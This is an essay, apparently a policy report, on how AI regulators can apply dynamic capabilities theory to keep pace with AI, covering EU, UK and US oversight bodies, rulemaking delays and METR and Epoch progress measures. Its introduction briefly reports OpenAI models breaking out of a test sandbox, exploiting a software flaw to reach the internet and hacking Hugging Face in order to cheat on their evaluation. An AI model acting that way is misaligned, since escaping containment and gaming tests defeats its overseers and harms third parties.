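# How AI regulators can keep pace with fast-changing AI capabilities

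## Dynamic capabilities and the work of an AI regulator

Governments oversee artificial intelligence (AI) through public bodies with very different powers. Some can fine a company or demand its internal documents. Others can only ask a company for early access to a model, test it and pass on what they learn. The term "AI oversight body" covers all of them, whether or not they can make binding rules. They all face the same timing problem. Developers release noticeably more capable models every few months, while a new law usually takes years and a government department can spend months filling a single specialist post.

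The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on AI safety in the United Kingdom, concluded that the most capable models are advancing faster than people can manage the risks, and that regulation will have to become more flexible to keep pace. Few would dispute this, but it is less clear what a flexible regulator does differently in its daily work.

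Events in the summer of 2026 illustrate the timing problem. On 2 August, the second anniversary of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission gained powers to police the developers of the most advanced models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that, only days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models broke out of a secure test environment, exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They did it to cheat on their own evaluation. A public body can usually revise its procedures after a shock of that size. Whether it can do so again the next year, after a different surprise and with different staff, depends mainly on how it is organised.

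### Routines and capabilities

Management scholars have studied a version of that question in firms since the early 1990s. David Teece, Gary Pisano and Amy Shuen gave the standard definition of a dynamic capability in 1997. They defined it as what enables a firm to "integrate, build, and reconfigure internal and external competences" when its surroundings are changing fast.

*The Dynamic Capabilities of Firms* (Teece and Pisano, 1994), an earlier paper by two of the three, explains the term. "Dynamic" refers to an environment in which innovation speeds up, timing matters and future markets are hard to predict. "Capabilities" refers to the part managers play in adapting an organisation's skills and resources to that environment. The theory sought to explain why companies such as IBM and Texas Instruments had built up valuable technology but often could not stay ahead with it alone. The firms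 that succeeded could respond in time and redeploy their existing skills and resources.

The theory's building block is the routine, a repeated way of working that an organisation keeps when individual staff leave. Teece and Pisano illustrate its importance with David Garvin's 1988 study of 18 factories that made room air conditioners. The factories' routines explained which of them made good units, while capital investment and automation did not. These routines included carrying customers' experience back into engineering decisions and coordinating with component suppliers. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter had earlier compared routines with genes because routines persist, new plants inherit them from old ones, and firms with better routines grow at the expense of the rest. *Dynamic Capabilities of the Public Sector* (Kattel, 2022) quotes the passage.

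An ordinary capability is the ability to do today's job, such as handling a filing or inspecting a firm. A dynamic capability is the ability to change an organisation's ordinary capabilities deliberately and repeatedly. Kattel stresses that dynamic capabilities also consist of routines, and this part of the definition matters most for a regulator. An agency has a dynamic capability if it continues to notice problems and rewrite its procedures after the official who began that work has left. A single rewrite, made because a gifted official saw trouble coming, is not enough because it depended on the luck of having that official.

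(The word "capability" unfortunately does double duty in this field. AI researchers use it for what a model can do, management scholars for what an organisation can do. An AI oversight body needs the second kind in order to cope with changes in the first.)

A regulator can be good at its ordinary work and still be unable to change. Doing that work well can even get in the way, since an office that needs all its staff to clear filings on time has nobody free to ask whether the form still makes sense. Technical changes that look small are especially easy to mishandle. Teece and Pisano cite research by Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark on makers of photolithographic equipment, the machines that print circuits onto chips. Successive generations of leading firms were badly hurt by innovations that looked minor but changed how the parts of the system had to fit together. The firms' routines for coordinating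 their engineers suited the old arrangement. A regulator could make the same mistake with an AI model that differs from its predecessor mainly in being able to use other software by itself. The change may look like one new feature, but an inspector whose checklist covers only the text a model produces would miss what the model does with that software.

### Sensing, seizing and reconfiguring

In a 2007 article, Teece divided dynamic capability into three kinds of activity. Sensing means finding and interpreting changes that may matter to the organisation's task. Seizing means committing authority and resources in response. Reconfiguring, which Teece and others also call transforming, means renewing staff, structure, budgets and working methods so that the response lasts.

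A hypothetical office receives reports of AI incidents. Its ordinary capability is processing them. A clerk assigns each report to one of six categories, an investigator looks into the serious ones, and the company gets an answer within a month. The categories date from a time when the typical incident was a chatbot giving someone harmful advice. Then companies begin to report that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, are entering computer systems without permission. The clerk files these reports under "other". The office still answers every report within a month, so its performance figures remain good.

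Sensing, in this office, could be a quarterly meeting at which two people read all the incident reports filed under "other" and ask outside specialists what they mean. If they conclude that unauthorised access by agents is a new type of incident, seizing requires somebody with the authority to add a category, tell companies what to report, and move an investigator onto the cases. The office will then discover that its investigators cannot read the logs an agent leaves behind. Reconfiguring means training them or hiring others, perhaps merging the team with the one that handles computer security, and stopping other work to fund the change.

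Each step can fail while the others work. The quarterly meeting may produce excellent memos that nobody with authority reads, or the head of the office may announce a new reporting category but leave the same overstretched investigators to deal with it. In a working organisation, all three steps go on at once, and what a retrained investigator can now learn from the logs informs the next quarterly meeting. The meeting is itself a small example of a dynamic capability, provided that it is held on a fixed schedule, someone is responsible for it, and its findings reach somebody who can change the form.

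### From the firm to the public body

Teece describes a firm with one overriding purpose and managers who have wide freedom to pursue it. A public body has neither, so each of the three steps works differently for a regulator.

For a firm, sensing means looking for anything that might make or lose money, and the firm eventually learns from its profits whether it looked in the right place. A regulator's legal mandate determines which changes it is responsible for, and an official who spots a danger outside that mandate can often do little more than write to another department. The regulator also gets weak feedback on how well it scans, because the harms it prevents don't appear in any accounts.

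Seizing differs even more between firms and regulators. A firm that responds late can lose business to competitors, but a regulator keeps its monopoly and faces pressure from ministers, legislators and courts instead. For Kattel, the main contrast between the two sectors is that political and policy changes, not markets, drive public organisations to alter their routines. Such pressure tends to come after something has visibly gone wrong, and it may push the regulator towards whatever the government of the day wants, which need not be better oversight. A company may also launch a product on a hunch, whereas an agency that imposes a duty or a fine has to show legal authority, a fair procedure and reasons that survive a legal challenge. These requirements slow the agency down, but they are justified because it is using the coercive power of the state. Seizing, for a regulator, therefore includes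 changing rules, and the regulator has to gather evidence that could stand up in court.

On reconfiguring, Teece and Pisano argue that capabilities "must be built because they cannot be bought", except by buying the firm, or the unit of it, that has them. A regulator cannot take over an AI laboratory. It can hire, borrow staff or sign contracts, but it must follow civil service rules on pay and recruitment and procurement rules on tendering. Because of these rules, managers who know which team they need may lack the power to assemble it.

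For Teece and Pisano, a capability is strategic only if rivals find it hard to copy, since otherwise they would compete the profits away. A regulator, by contrast, has good reason to want others to copy its capabilities. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts it among the successes of the UK's AI Security Institute that ten other countries have set up similar organisations and that non-profit groups use its testing tools. But the obstacles to copying that protect a successful firm also make it harder for one government to learn from another. An organisation's routines depend on one another, so partial imitation "may yield zero benefits", in Teece and Pisano's words. A country can easily copy an institute's name and organisation chart, but it may gain nothing from them without the routines behind them.

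Kattel, a professor at University College London, has adapted the three steps for public organisations as sense-making routines, for gathering and assessing information; connecting routines, for building coalitions inside and outside the organisation and winning legitimacy for a new approach; and shaping routines, for setting a new direction, giving it resources and making it part of long-term practice. The main change is the addition of connecting routines, which make winning consent a distinct part of the process.

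That addition accounts for a difference between firms and governments that the original theory had no reason to consider. A firm's board can in principle order all three steps, whereas in government the steps often belong to different institutions. One body tests models, a minister decides whether the results call for action, a legislature grants the power to act, and a finance ministry controls the money for new staff. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee defends a division of this kind for the UK, arguing that experts should inform decisions about which risks society accepts, but that the government should make them because it is accountable to Parliament. That is a reasonable position in a democracy, but it means that a testing institute with very good routines may belong to a system that responds slowly. Anyone judging the system therefore has to know who holds which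 powers.

### The oversight bodies and their legal powers

Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has had the power to demand documentation from developers of frontier models (the most capable models at a given time), conduct evaluations and request access to the models. A company that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, as Stan reported. In principle, one institution can therefore both sense and seize. However, the usefulness of its power to evaluate depends on its evaluators, and its evaluation unit was small when the powers began.

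The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, monitors the development of AI, evaluates risks to national security and public safety, and informs policymakers. It describes itself as a research organisation inside a government department, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee states that it "is not a regulator". Companies voluntarily let it test models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit these tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, a count based on the government's own annual report, and warn that the institute's access to models has come under threat.

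The British record is decent evidence that voluntary access can support good sensing, but it offers much less assurance about what would happen in a serious dispute. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a new model before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the public testers and the company disagree about safety. The ten gaps it found in the UK's framework include no legal right to model access, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to restrict or halt deployment. Better testing would not fill the last of these gaps, because it limits what the state can do after it finds a problem, not what it can find out.

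The United States has a counterpart in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name matches a September 2026 executive order in which President Trump told all departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

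The center's testing also depends on agreements that companies may decline to sign. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to evaluations before release, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated agreements dating from 2024. The tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) explains that the order provides for a framework, also voluntary, under which the government could have access to a model for up to 30 days. Officials finished the framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*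 (2026) appeared in September.

An executive can remake such a center about as easily as it made it. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, found in November that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, which Congress had begun asking about in August. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will bias the findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the center influence and money. Both may be right. For the theory, the end of publication matters more than the line of reporting, because Congress, the states and other regulators cannot act on test results they never see. A statute would make the center more secure, and Roll Call's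 *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June the House Science Committee advanced a bill to provide one.

Two states have given public offices a legal right to information from AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act places a new AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. In both states the attorney general can sue developers for penalties. Both are mainly transparency laws, and neither gives the state offices a general right to test a model before its release.

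Sector regulators had binding powers long before anyone applied those powers to AI. ABC News contrasts CAISSI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. Regulators of medicines, banks and telephone networks have comparable authority in their fields, and they encounter AI as a component of something they already oversee. Their powers apply to the car, the medical device or the bank, so a general-purpose model offered to everyone for any use may concern half a dozen of these agencies without clearly being the responsibility of any one.

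## Whether the theory holds for public agencies

Most of the quantitative evidence for dynamic capabilities theory comes from firms, because researchers can check whether firms that deliberately renew themselves earn more than firms that don't. The evidence on public agencies consists mainly of case studies and interviews. It still makes sense to start with the evidence on firms, because if the theory failed for them, there would be little reason to try it in government.

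### The evidence from firms

Fainshmidt, Pezeshkan and colleagues (2016), in the meta-analysis *Dynamic Capabilities and Organizational Performance*, found a correlation of 0.296 between dynamic capabilities and performance, after correcting for imprecise measurement, which makes real relationships look weaker than they are. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation in performance that goes along with variation in dynamic capabilities, which is just under 9%. If both follow a bell curve, a firm in the top half on dynamic capabilities has about a 60% chance of being in the top half on performance, compared with 50% if there were no link.

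That link is modest, and part of it may exist because success funds dynamic capabilities rather than resulting from them. A profitable company can afford a research department and a team that does nothing but watch the market.

In the same meta-analysis, Fainshmidt and colleagues also tested whether dynamic capabilities benefit firms more where technology changes faster, and they found no evidence that they do. The regulator of a fast-moving technology may still need the ability to change. But an official who asks the finance ministry for a horizon-scanning unit cannot cite research on firms to show that the pace of AI will make the unit unusually valuable.

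The research conflicts on this point. Karna, Richter and Riesenkampff (2016), in *Revisiting the Role of the Environment in the Capabilities–Financial Performance Relationship*, analysed 115 studies and found that a changing environment strengthened the effect of both dynamic and ordinary capabilities on financial performance. The disagreement may arise because one team classified environments by how fast an industry's technology changes and the other by whether conditions in general were stable or changing.

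Karna and colleagues' main result, which matters more for a regulator's budget, is that ordinary and dynamic capabilities had effects of similar size. They also found that the two were closely associated, and concluded that the evidence does not support treating dynamic capabilities as superior.

An agency that feels left behind by AI may be tempted to shift staff from routine work to foresight. Suppose an office with twenty inspectors moves five of them into a new foresight team. The backlog of incident reports grows, and the reports that would have revealed a new type of incident go unread. The foresight team now has to learn from conferences and newspapers what it could have learned sooner from the office's own files. In such an agency, routine work supplies much of the information needed for sensing, and any reform eventually has to take effect in that work. The close association between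 the two kinds of capability is consistent with this, although it could also mean only that well-run organisations tend to do everything well.

Fainshmidt and colleagues separate lower-order dynamic capabilities, which change an organisation's daily work, from higher-order ones, which change the lower-order capabilities. In a testing institute, a lower-order capability would be a routine for updating the set of tests whenever a new model appears. A higher-order one would be a yearly review of whether that routine still catches what it should. Higher-order capabilities were more strongly linked to performance, and part of their benefit came through the lower-order ones. A regulator can therefore get some value from reviewing how it learns, but it needs working lower-order routines that the review can improve.

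How far the theory applies to public agencies depends on what "performance" means. In a separate assessment of the literature, *An empirical assessment of the dynamic capabilities–performance relationship*, Pezeshkan, Fainshmidt and colleagues found that support for the relationship varied with the type of capability, the measure of performance and the research design. If the result changes from one business measure to another, we should not expect the figure of 0.296 to hold for an organisation whose job is to prevent accidents.

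### Three objections

Management scholars have also criticized the theory's logic. In 2009 Richard Arend and Philip Bromiley argued that it lacked a coherent foundation and that its supporters risked explaining success by capabilities they had inferred from success. For example, someone might infer that a regulator had dynamic capabilities because it coped with a new technology, then treat its coping as evidence that such capabilities help. Kattel describes the same circular reasoning in business research, citing a review that found that most measures of dynamic capabilities capture outputs and outcomes but not the routines themselves.

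The best reply to the charge of circularity is to define the capability by things an observer can see before the results are in. Kathleen Eisenhardt and Jeffrey Martin did this in 2000, when they described dynamic capabilities as specific, identifiable processes such as product development and forming alliances. Kattel proposes something similar for government. He asks, for example, whether an organisation has practices for developing its employees' core skills and for securing managers' attention and resources for new initiatives. A failing agency could score well on both questions, and a successful one badly, so the definition is not circular. This makes the theory testable, but someone still has to compare the scores with separately measured results. Until then, the theory gives a regulator a sensible list of things to examine but no firm prediction about what they will achieve.

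Sidney Winter, one of the two economists who compared routines with genes, pointed out in 2003 that organisations can change without any dynamic capability, through what he called ad hoc problem solving. People leave their usual work to deal with an emergency, then return to it. This is often chaotic, but it costs little when there is no emergency, whereas a dynamic capability needs specialised staff who must be paid all the time. An organisation that rarely has to change may therefore be better off improvising.

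Whether a standing team is cheaper than improvising depends on how often surprises happen. Suppose a standing team of model testers costs £2 million a year, and each time a model with an unexpected ability appears, an improvised taskforce would cost £700,000 more than using the team, counting the harm done while the taskforce assembles. Improvising is then cheaper with two such surprises a year, but more expensive with three. New AI models arrive often enough that Winter's argument probably supports a standing team for testing them. It is weaker support for a permanent unit to handle something that happens once a decade, such as redrawing the boundaries between two regulators. However frequent the surprises, a team that has practised on chatbots saves nothing if the next one has little in common with them.

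Eisenhardt and Martin also argued that the form of effective dynamic capabilities depends on how fast a market changes. In their account, the capabilities that work in moderately changing markets look like ordinary organisational procedures, with analysis, defined steps and fairly predictable results. In very fast markets those procedures break down, and managers do better with a few simple rules and what they can learn from quick experiments. Their example was Yahoo, where managers could make any alliance deal that followed two rules: it could not be exclusive, and the basic service had to be free to users.

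(The rules in question guide an organisation's own staff. They are not regulations that companies have to obey.)

A simple rule such as "test any model that can operate other software by itself within two weeks of release" is easy for an AI oversight body to remember, and nobody has to rewrite it for each new product. But a public agency can't leave everything else to improvisation, because two companies in the same position are entitled to the same treatment. Eisenhardt and Martin also regarded simple routines as fragile, because they depend heavily on the experience of the people using them and little is written down. An agency whose experienced staff leave for AI companies would lose the routine with them. Simple rules therefore seem best suited to the start of the process, when officials decide what to look at and how soon, with a fuller procedure for any decision that binds a company.

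They also argued that effective dynamic capabilities have a good deal in common across firms, even when firms develop them by different routes. This is bad for a firm, since rivals can catch up, but it should encourage regulators, because a new AI institute may be able to borrow established practices.

### Studies of public organisations

Piening (2013), in *Dynamic Capabilities in Public Organizations*, reviewed the existing work and found that public management scholars had given the theory little attention. He proposed a model for future research, which offers hypotheses more than results about what produces dynamic capabilities in a public body, what they consist of and what effects they have.

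Two of its ideas are still useful here. First, experience alone doesn't produce a dynamic capability. Piening draws on work by Maurizio Zollo and Winter, who held that managers also have to decide to spend time and money on putting lessons into words and writing them down. An agency that gets through an AI incident but never writes up how it did so gains little beyond the experience itself. Second, he connects the theory with absorptive capacity, an organisation's ability to recognise, understand and use outside knowledge. That ability depends largely on what the organisation already knows about related matters. A regulator with no machine-learning specialists will struggle to learn from a technical paper on AI, and may not be able to tell which papers matter.

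Kattel tried out his version of the theory on three organisations that other governments admire: the UK's Government Digital Service, the city government of Barcelona and the Swedish innovation agency Vinnova. His study draws on 48 interviews held between December 2019 and October 2021, most of them with leaders, middle managers and others who had driven the changes.

The British case has the clearest results. The government set up the Digital Service in 2011 after a series of expensive computer failures, and required its approval for major government IT projects, a power that most innovation teams lack. The service broke up large contracts and opened an online marketplace for smaller suppliers. In 2009, fewer than twenty companies held 80% of the government's £16 billion annual IT spending. By October 2018, according to OECD figures that Kattel quotes, the marketplace had almost 5,100 suppliers,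 more than 92% of them small or medium-sized. The service also created a civil service career path for digital specialists to give their skills a permanent place in government.

Kattel identifies political backing and new managers as sources of dynamic capability in all three cases, and the creation of a new organisation as a further source in the British case. The managers had not worked in the civil service before, and each took up a newly created post with no inherited way of doing the job. This plausibly explains how change starts, but gives less reason to expect it to last. A capability that depends on an outsider with a minister's support may be lost when either of them leaves. Kattel mentions the Digital Service's "seeming demise", and Vinnova's changes were still at an early stage when he wrote. The career path seems more likely to last, because it can remain in place after the people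 who designed it have left.

Kattel acknowledges that the interviews give mostly an insider's view and that he chose the cases for their reputation, and he calls for research on organisations where the attempt failed. Without such research, it is unclear whether unsuccessful agencies also had political backing and energetic outsiders. None of the three organisations he studied is a regulator. The Digital Service came closest because it controlled spending, but the spending was by other parts of the government, which don't usually sue.

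Research that Kattel reviews suggests another difference, which is how much political attention an agency gets. Several of the agencies behind successful innovation policy in countries such as Finland, Israel and Singapore began at the edge of government, where politicians interfered less and there was room to experiment. A regulator that can fine the world's largest technology companies will soon attract politicians' attention.

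### A financial regulator that adopted AI

*Driving Strategic Innovation Through AI Adoption in Government Financial Regulators* (Merlano Porras, Arregoces Castillo and colleagues, 2025), a project led from Purdue University, applies the three steps of sensing, seizing and reconfiguring directly to one unnamed national financial regulator. It examines how the regulator adopted AI for its own work, not how it oversees banks' use of AI or how anyone oversees AI developers.

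The team worked from internal documents dated March to July 2024 and interviewed nobody. The documents included minutes of 20 meetings, 10 progress reports, about 300 system log entries and 40 user feedback forms. Two researchers separately coded a sample of the material, and their agreement was good (a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance).

Under sensing, the regulator found that 60% of its older computer systems could handle real-time data. Fewer than 30% of staff were proficient with AI tools, although 82% said they were confident about putting AI to use. The regulator then gathered 80 participants to propose and rank uses for AI, such as spotting irregular transactions, and screened the proposals for ethical problems. Under seizing, it tested selected tools in a closed environment, often with anonymised or synthetic data. User feedback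 on one tool led to a redesign that raised its usability rating from 40% to 80%. Under reconfiguring, it appointed people responsible for AI products and for data, set up a committee on model risk, and planned to train 90% of employees within two years.

This study gives the most concrete description available of routines inside a regulator, but its claims about cause are harder to accept. Merlano Porras and colleagues write that the routines sped up projects and got more proposals past the pilot stage. Five months of documents from one agency, with no comparison agency, can't establish that. The documents also come from the people running the programme, who had good reason to record progress. The team proposes interviews and longer studies as next steps.

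The dates in the study's list of documents also raise doubt about the order of the theory's steps. Merlano Porras and colleagues say that the regulator had to sense an opportunity and then seize it before it could reconfigure itself. Yet the regulator announced its new AI roles and committees in April 2024 and chartered the model risk committee in May. The minutes of the workshop on possible uses date from 22 May, and the progress report on the test environment from June. Much of the reorganisation seems to have come first. That may have been wise, since it is useful to have a committee with authority to approve a tool in place before anyone builds the tool. An AI oversight body that finished sensing and seizing before it reorganised would probably reorganise too late.

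The one link between this case and oversight is a handbook for the regulator's supervisors. The regulator began adding lessons from its pilots to the handbook, so that what it learned from using AI could shape how it inspects banks that use AI. The handbook was still a draft when the study period ended.

### Gene therapies and automated vehicles

The study closest to the problem of AI oversight is *Regulatory Capacity* (Keller and colleagues, 2026), a September working paper from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center. It examines how regulators keep up with a technology that other people are inventing. Keller and colleagues took strategies that firms use to build absorptive capacity and looked for them in American public agencies, comparing regulators of gene therapies with regulators of connected and automated vehicles.

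The two technologies came under very different institutions. A single federal agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), regulates gene therapies, including those that use the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and developers must clear its investigational new drug process before testing a treatment on people. The scientific questions are hard. A cure may wear off, or harm may appear years later, while patients with fatal diseases press for access now. But the new treatments fit into a procedure that already existed.

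Automated vehicles did not fit American law, which had treated the driver separately from the vehicle and the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets safety standards for vehicles, a separate federal agency oversees commercial trucks and buses, and the states license drivers, police their behaviour and help maintain the roads. When software does the driving, the vehicle is also the driver, and this division of responsibility no longer makes sense. The makers of photolithographic equipment had the same problem, because their routines suited an older arrangement of the equipment's parts.

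Keller and colleagues found that public agencies used several strategies to base their decisions on relevant expertise, some of which overlapped with what firms do. The main difference was that the agencies treated absorptive capacity as a public good, worth increasing wherever it was, whereas a firm builds it for its own benefit and would rather its competitors had less of it. In two of the practices, which Keller and colleagues call "convening" and "seeding", an agency spends its own resources to help outsiders take in new knowledge, translate it and put it to use.

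Convening brings people together, and seeding helps something start elsewhere. An AI oversight agency might convene developers, hospital managers and academic testers to agree on what a useful safety test of a medical chatbot would measure. It might seed by paying a university group to build the test and teach others to run it. The agency can later draw on expertise that it could never have afforded to employ. It still needs enough specialists of its own to judge the outsiders' work, particularly when the people who know the most work for the companies under discussion.

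The evidence appears to come from an interview project with the same lead researcher (Ann Keller of the University of California, Berkeley), the same two cases and the same central concept. *The Capacity Challenge*, a project page from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, describes a plan to study four cases and gather data on budgets and staff that might show changes in capacity over time. The project's published interview data, *The capacity challenge* (2023), covers 33 interviews with regulators, company leaders, scientists, consultants and lawyers, 19 on gene editing and 14 on vehicles. Fourteen of the transcripts are public, and they date from July 2018 to April 2020.

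According to the summary that accompanies the data, agencies with enough money made investments similar to those of firms. Agencies without enough money found other ways to strengthen their technical knowledge, which they sometimes preferred because building a team would have taken too long. In many cases, agencies did not lag behind companies in understanding the technology, which contradicts the common view that regulators are hopelessly outmatched. This finding deserves some weight because the project interviewed people on both sides, but only limited weight because the researchers found many interviewees through other interviewees' recommendations, and regulators have an interest in describing themselves as competent. The interviews are also more than six years old, and Keller and colleagues note that support for public expertise is declining.

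Earlier papers from the project show how different the two cases were. Keller and Taymor (2019), in *Public Sector Technical Capacity*, present the FDA as close to a best case, with strong support from Congress and legal foundations that go back to the 1930s. The agency was consistently present in the scientific communities working on gene editing, and its earlier experience with gene therapies prepared it adequately for CRISPR. Piening's account of absorptive capacity would predict this, since the FDA already knew a great deal about the nearest older technology. Taylor (2019), in *Keeping up with the Technology*, describes agencies at different levels of government as "muddling through" in their investments in staff and other resources while they tried both to promote automated driving and to keep the roads safe.

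The split in authority also seems to have affected what people expected of the technology. Using the same 33 interviews, Mukherjee, Posch and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing regulatory processes in genome editing and autonomous vehicles*, found that people working on gene editing largely expected it to reduce medical harm, while people working on vehicles disagreed about whether automation would make driving safer or more dangerous. They attribute part of the difference to the regulatory institutions. An established approval process gives everyone a shared idea of what counts as a risk and who decides. With only two cases, however, much of the difference could come from the technologies themselves, since a medicine is given to a consenting patient while a self-driving car shares the road with people who haven't agreed to the risk.

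General-purpose AI looks more like the vehicles than the gene therapies. Several agencies share responsibility for it, and a model that acts by itself blurs the legal distinction between a tool and its user, much as a self-driving car blurs the distinction between vehicle and driver. Political support is another reason for caution. According to the summary of the interview data, the agencies in the study controlled access to markets, and companies often supported them because a stamp of safety or effectiveness was valuable. The researchers think this support may help an agency get the money and legitimacy it needs to maintain its expertise. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test models but do not license them. A developer may welcome the free search for vulnerabilities but has much less to gain from a strong tester than a drug company has from a respected FDA.

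## Comparing the speed of AI change with the speed of regulation

When CRISPR arrived, the FDA could draw on its experience with older gene therapies, but an AI regulator may have only a few months between one notable model and the next. Whether the regulator is too slow depends on how long it takes to respond and how much the models change in the meantime, both of which can be roughly measured.

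### Four parts of the delay

Response lag is the time between when a capability appears and when a regulator's response takes effect. It has four stages. Detection ends when the oversight body learns about the capability, and decision ends when someone with authority chooses a response. Rule change ends when the new text is legally in force. Compliance ends when companies have to follow the new text and the regulator can enforce it.

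Different remedies shorten different parts of the delay. Ten more testers might shorten detection by weeks, but they would not shorten a two-year transition period. A regulator that can already order a company to fix a problem may not need a rule change. The parts can also overlap, for example when companies start to comply with a draft rule.

The EU's AI Act shows how regulation can fall behind AI capabilities. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. It had no rules for models without a particular purpose. Eleven months earlier, OpenAI had published GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many tasks without special training for each. The Act's response to general-purpose models took 75 months, counted from the publication of GPT-3.

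| Part | Began | Ended | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | May 2020: OpenAI publishes GPT-3 | November 2021: a draft of the Act first deals with general-purpose systems | 18 |
| Decision | November 2021 | December 2023: the EU's lawmakers agree on the rules | 25 |
| Rule change | December 2023 | August 2024: the Act enters into force | 8 |
| Compliance | August 2024 | August 2026: the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models | 24 |

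Some of these boundaries are a matter of judgement. Officials had noticed general-purpose systems by November 2021, but that month's draft left most of them outside the rules. The European Parliament proposed specific duties for the underlying models only in June 2023, after ChatGPT had made the subject hard to avoid. Developers' duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them, and developers of models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

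Formal adoption took only eight of the 75 months, and the waiting period that followed was three times as long. Companies needed some of that time to work out what the law required of them, and the Commission needed it to hire staff. (Lawmakers have since postponed other parts of the Act through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus.)

American states have moved faster than the European Union. In California, Senator Scott Wiener introduced a first bill on frontier models in February 2024. The governor vetoed it that September, asked a group of experts for advice, and signed its successor, SB 53, a year later. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, 23 months after the first bill was introduced. New York's RAISE Act was introduced in March 2025 and is due to take effect in January 2027, about 22 months later. Both laws are much narrower than the AI Act, which covers everything from toys to border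 control in 27 countries, so the difference in speed reflects the size of the task more than the diligence of the lawmakers.

### How long American agencies take

A regulator that writes rules under an existing law doesn't need a new one, but it still has to follow a procedure. An American federal agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites comments, answers them and publishes a final version, which companies can challenge in court. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 16 rules it traced at four agencies took about four years on average, and the slowest took nearly 14. In 2012 it found that 58 significant workplace safety standards had taken more than seven years on average.

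Many lawyers argue that procedural requirements have slowed federal rulemaking. Under their "ossification thesis", each added requirement for analysis, White House review or judicial scrutiny causes more delay, until agencies avoid making rules where they can. In a 2010 study, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested whether federal rules from 1983 to 2006 took longer to finish when they faced more requirements. They found little sign of this, and some requirements were associated with faster completion, at least early in a rule's life. Their 2012 study examined Department of the Interior rules from 1950 to 1990, a period in which courts and presidents added many of the requirements. They concluded that ossification was neither as serious nor as widespread as proponents of the thesis believed.

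Richard Pierce, a scholar of administrative law, replied that most federal rules are minor, so averages over thousands of them hide the delays to the few important ones. His objection matters for AI because rules on frontier models would be among these few contested rules. The Yackees also measured mainly the time after an agency had published its proposal, which leaves out the time it took to notice the problem and prepare a response. Their results give little reason to think that cutting the comment procedure would make a regulator quick. For an agency new to AI, more of the delay may well come from detecting problems and deciding what to do about them.

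### Two measures of AI progress

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of their progress, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The organisation pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the human time at which that chance is 50%.

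A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Models usually finish much faster, so it doesn't mean that a model works alone for two hours. A model's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks instead of being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed around a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

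In a January update, METR (2026) put the doubling time from 2019 to 2025 at 196 days, or about six and a half months. In METR's data for more recent models, growth has sped up to about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. In METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

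These rates are more reliable than the horizon of any single model. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over 20. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

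The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a broader measure, the Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and gives more weight to those that best tell models apart. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, higher than the trend predicted, though they cautioned that this is a single data point.

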